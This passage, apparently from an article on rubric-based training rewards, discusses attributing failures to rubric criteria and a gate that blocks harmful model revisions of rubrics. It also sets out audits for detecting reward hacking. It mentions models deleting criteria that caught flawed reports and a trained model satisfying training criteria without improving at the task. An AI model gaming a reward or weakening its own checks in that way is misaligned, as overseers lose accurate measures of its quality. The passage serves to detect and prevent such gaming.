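|---|---|---|
| 1, flawed | Antibiotics | Antibiotics: 1 credit |
| 2, flawed | Warning signs, urgent care | ½ credit each |
| 3, flawed | Warning signs, urgent care, humidifier | ⅓ credit each |
| 4, good | Humidifier | Humidifier: 1 blame |
| 5, good | None | None |

The equal split comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. If we add the criteria to the rubric in random order, Answer 2 starts to fail when we add the first of its two unmet criteria, and each is equally likely to come first.

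The antibiotics criterion has to stay, because answer 1 fails no other criterion. The humidifier criterion should go, because removing it lets a good answer pass and every flawed answer still fails. Either the warning signs or the urgent care criterion could go without changing any verdict, but removing both would let answer 2 pass, so the shares need recalculating after each change. The method works only for rubrics that an answer must meet in full, not for those that add up points.

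By this measure, self-review removed the wrong criteria. The models deleted 186 criteria from the security rubrics. Of these, 78 were each the only criterion to catch at least one flawed report, and 2 had failed a correct report.

The researchers then built a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. It rejects changes that delete the only criterion that catches a flawed report, or that add a criterion that fails a correct one. It also freezes criteria that came from people or from marked reports. They tested the gate on ten series of revisions that had been making rubrics worse. In nine, the rubric stayed within five points of its starting quality. In the tenth, a model reworded a criterion so heavily that the gate treated it as new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

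This is stronger evidence that the gate prevents harm than that it makes revision useful, since a developer could also have protected all ten rubrics by refusing every change. A simpler gate, which rejected a whole revision if results got worse on a small set of marked reports, refused every change in nine of the ten series. In the other, it accepted a revision that cut the pass rate for correct reports from 96% to 71%. On a set of human-labeled summaries, the unrevised rubric passed 78% of the accurate ones. After unrestricted revision, the rubric passed 69% with the more detailed gate and 59% with the simpler one.

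The experiments used only Claude models to write, revise and apply the rubrics. Still, they are a reason for caution about online elicitation, DR Tulu and RubricArmor, which all let a model write new requirements without consulting human verdicts. Those methods have improved results on outside tests, but a developer using them on a new task can't assume that the added requirements match what users want.

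### A practical audit

The cheapest test is to edit copies of a few hundred ordinary answers before training, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and grade both versions. Naming relevant tests or conditions without saying anything useful about them shouldn't raise the score, and neither should adding something harmful or unnecessary. Removing the main recommendation should change the score clearly more than rewording does. The summed medical reward failed this test, so a developer who ran the test would have had reason to fix the reward before paying for training.

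Developers should also test the rubric on answers that people have marked as good or bad. They should report separately the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad answers that fail, because a rubric that rejects nearly everything can have high overall accuracy. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two marked examples of each rare flaw. With only one, their gate could not detect the need for the criterion that catches that flaw.

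Developers should keep some criteria out of the training reward. Ideally, people write these criteria separately and focus on what matters most to the user, as with the physicians' consensus criteria in HealthBench. If the training score rises while the score on these criteria falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training criteria without getting better at the task. At a few checkpoints, a stronger judge should also regrade a sample of answers on the training criteria to check the original grades.

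Finally, graders should compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without seeing the rubric. Their instructions shouldn't favor short or long answers, and the developer should report average lengths alongside the results. For high-stakes uses, the graders should include people with the relevant expertise. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, one group of physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and another group compared their answers with the models'. The second group reviewed 3,500 responses for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions.

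Together these checks help locate a fault. If the stronger judge rejects many of the points the training judge awarded, the developer needs a better judge or stricter rules for evidence. If it upholds those points but readers still prefer the original model, the fault is more likely to be in the criteria or in how the formula combines them. Regrading the same answers with grouped criteria, or with one overall judgment, can help show which.
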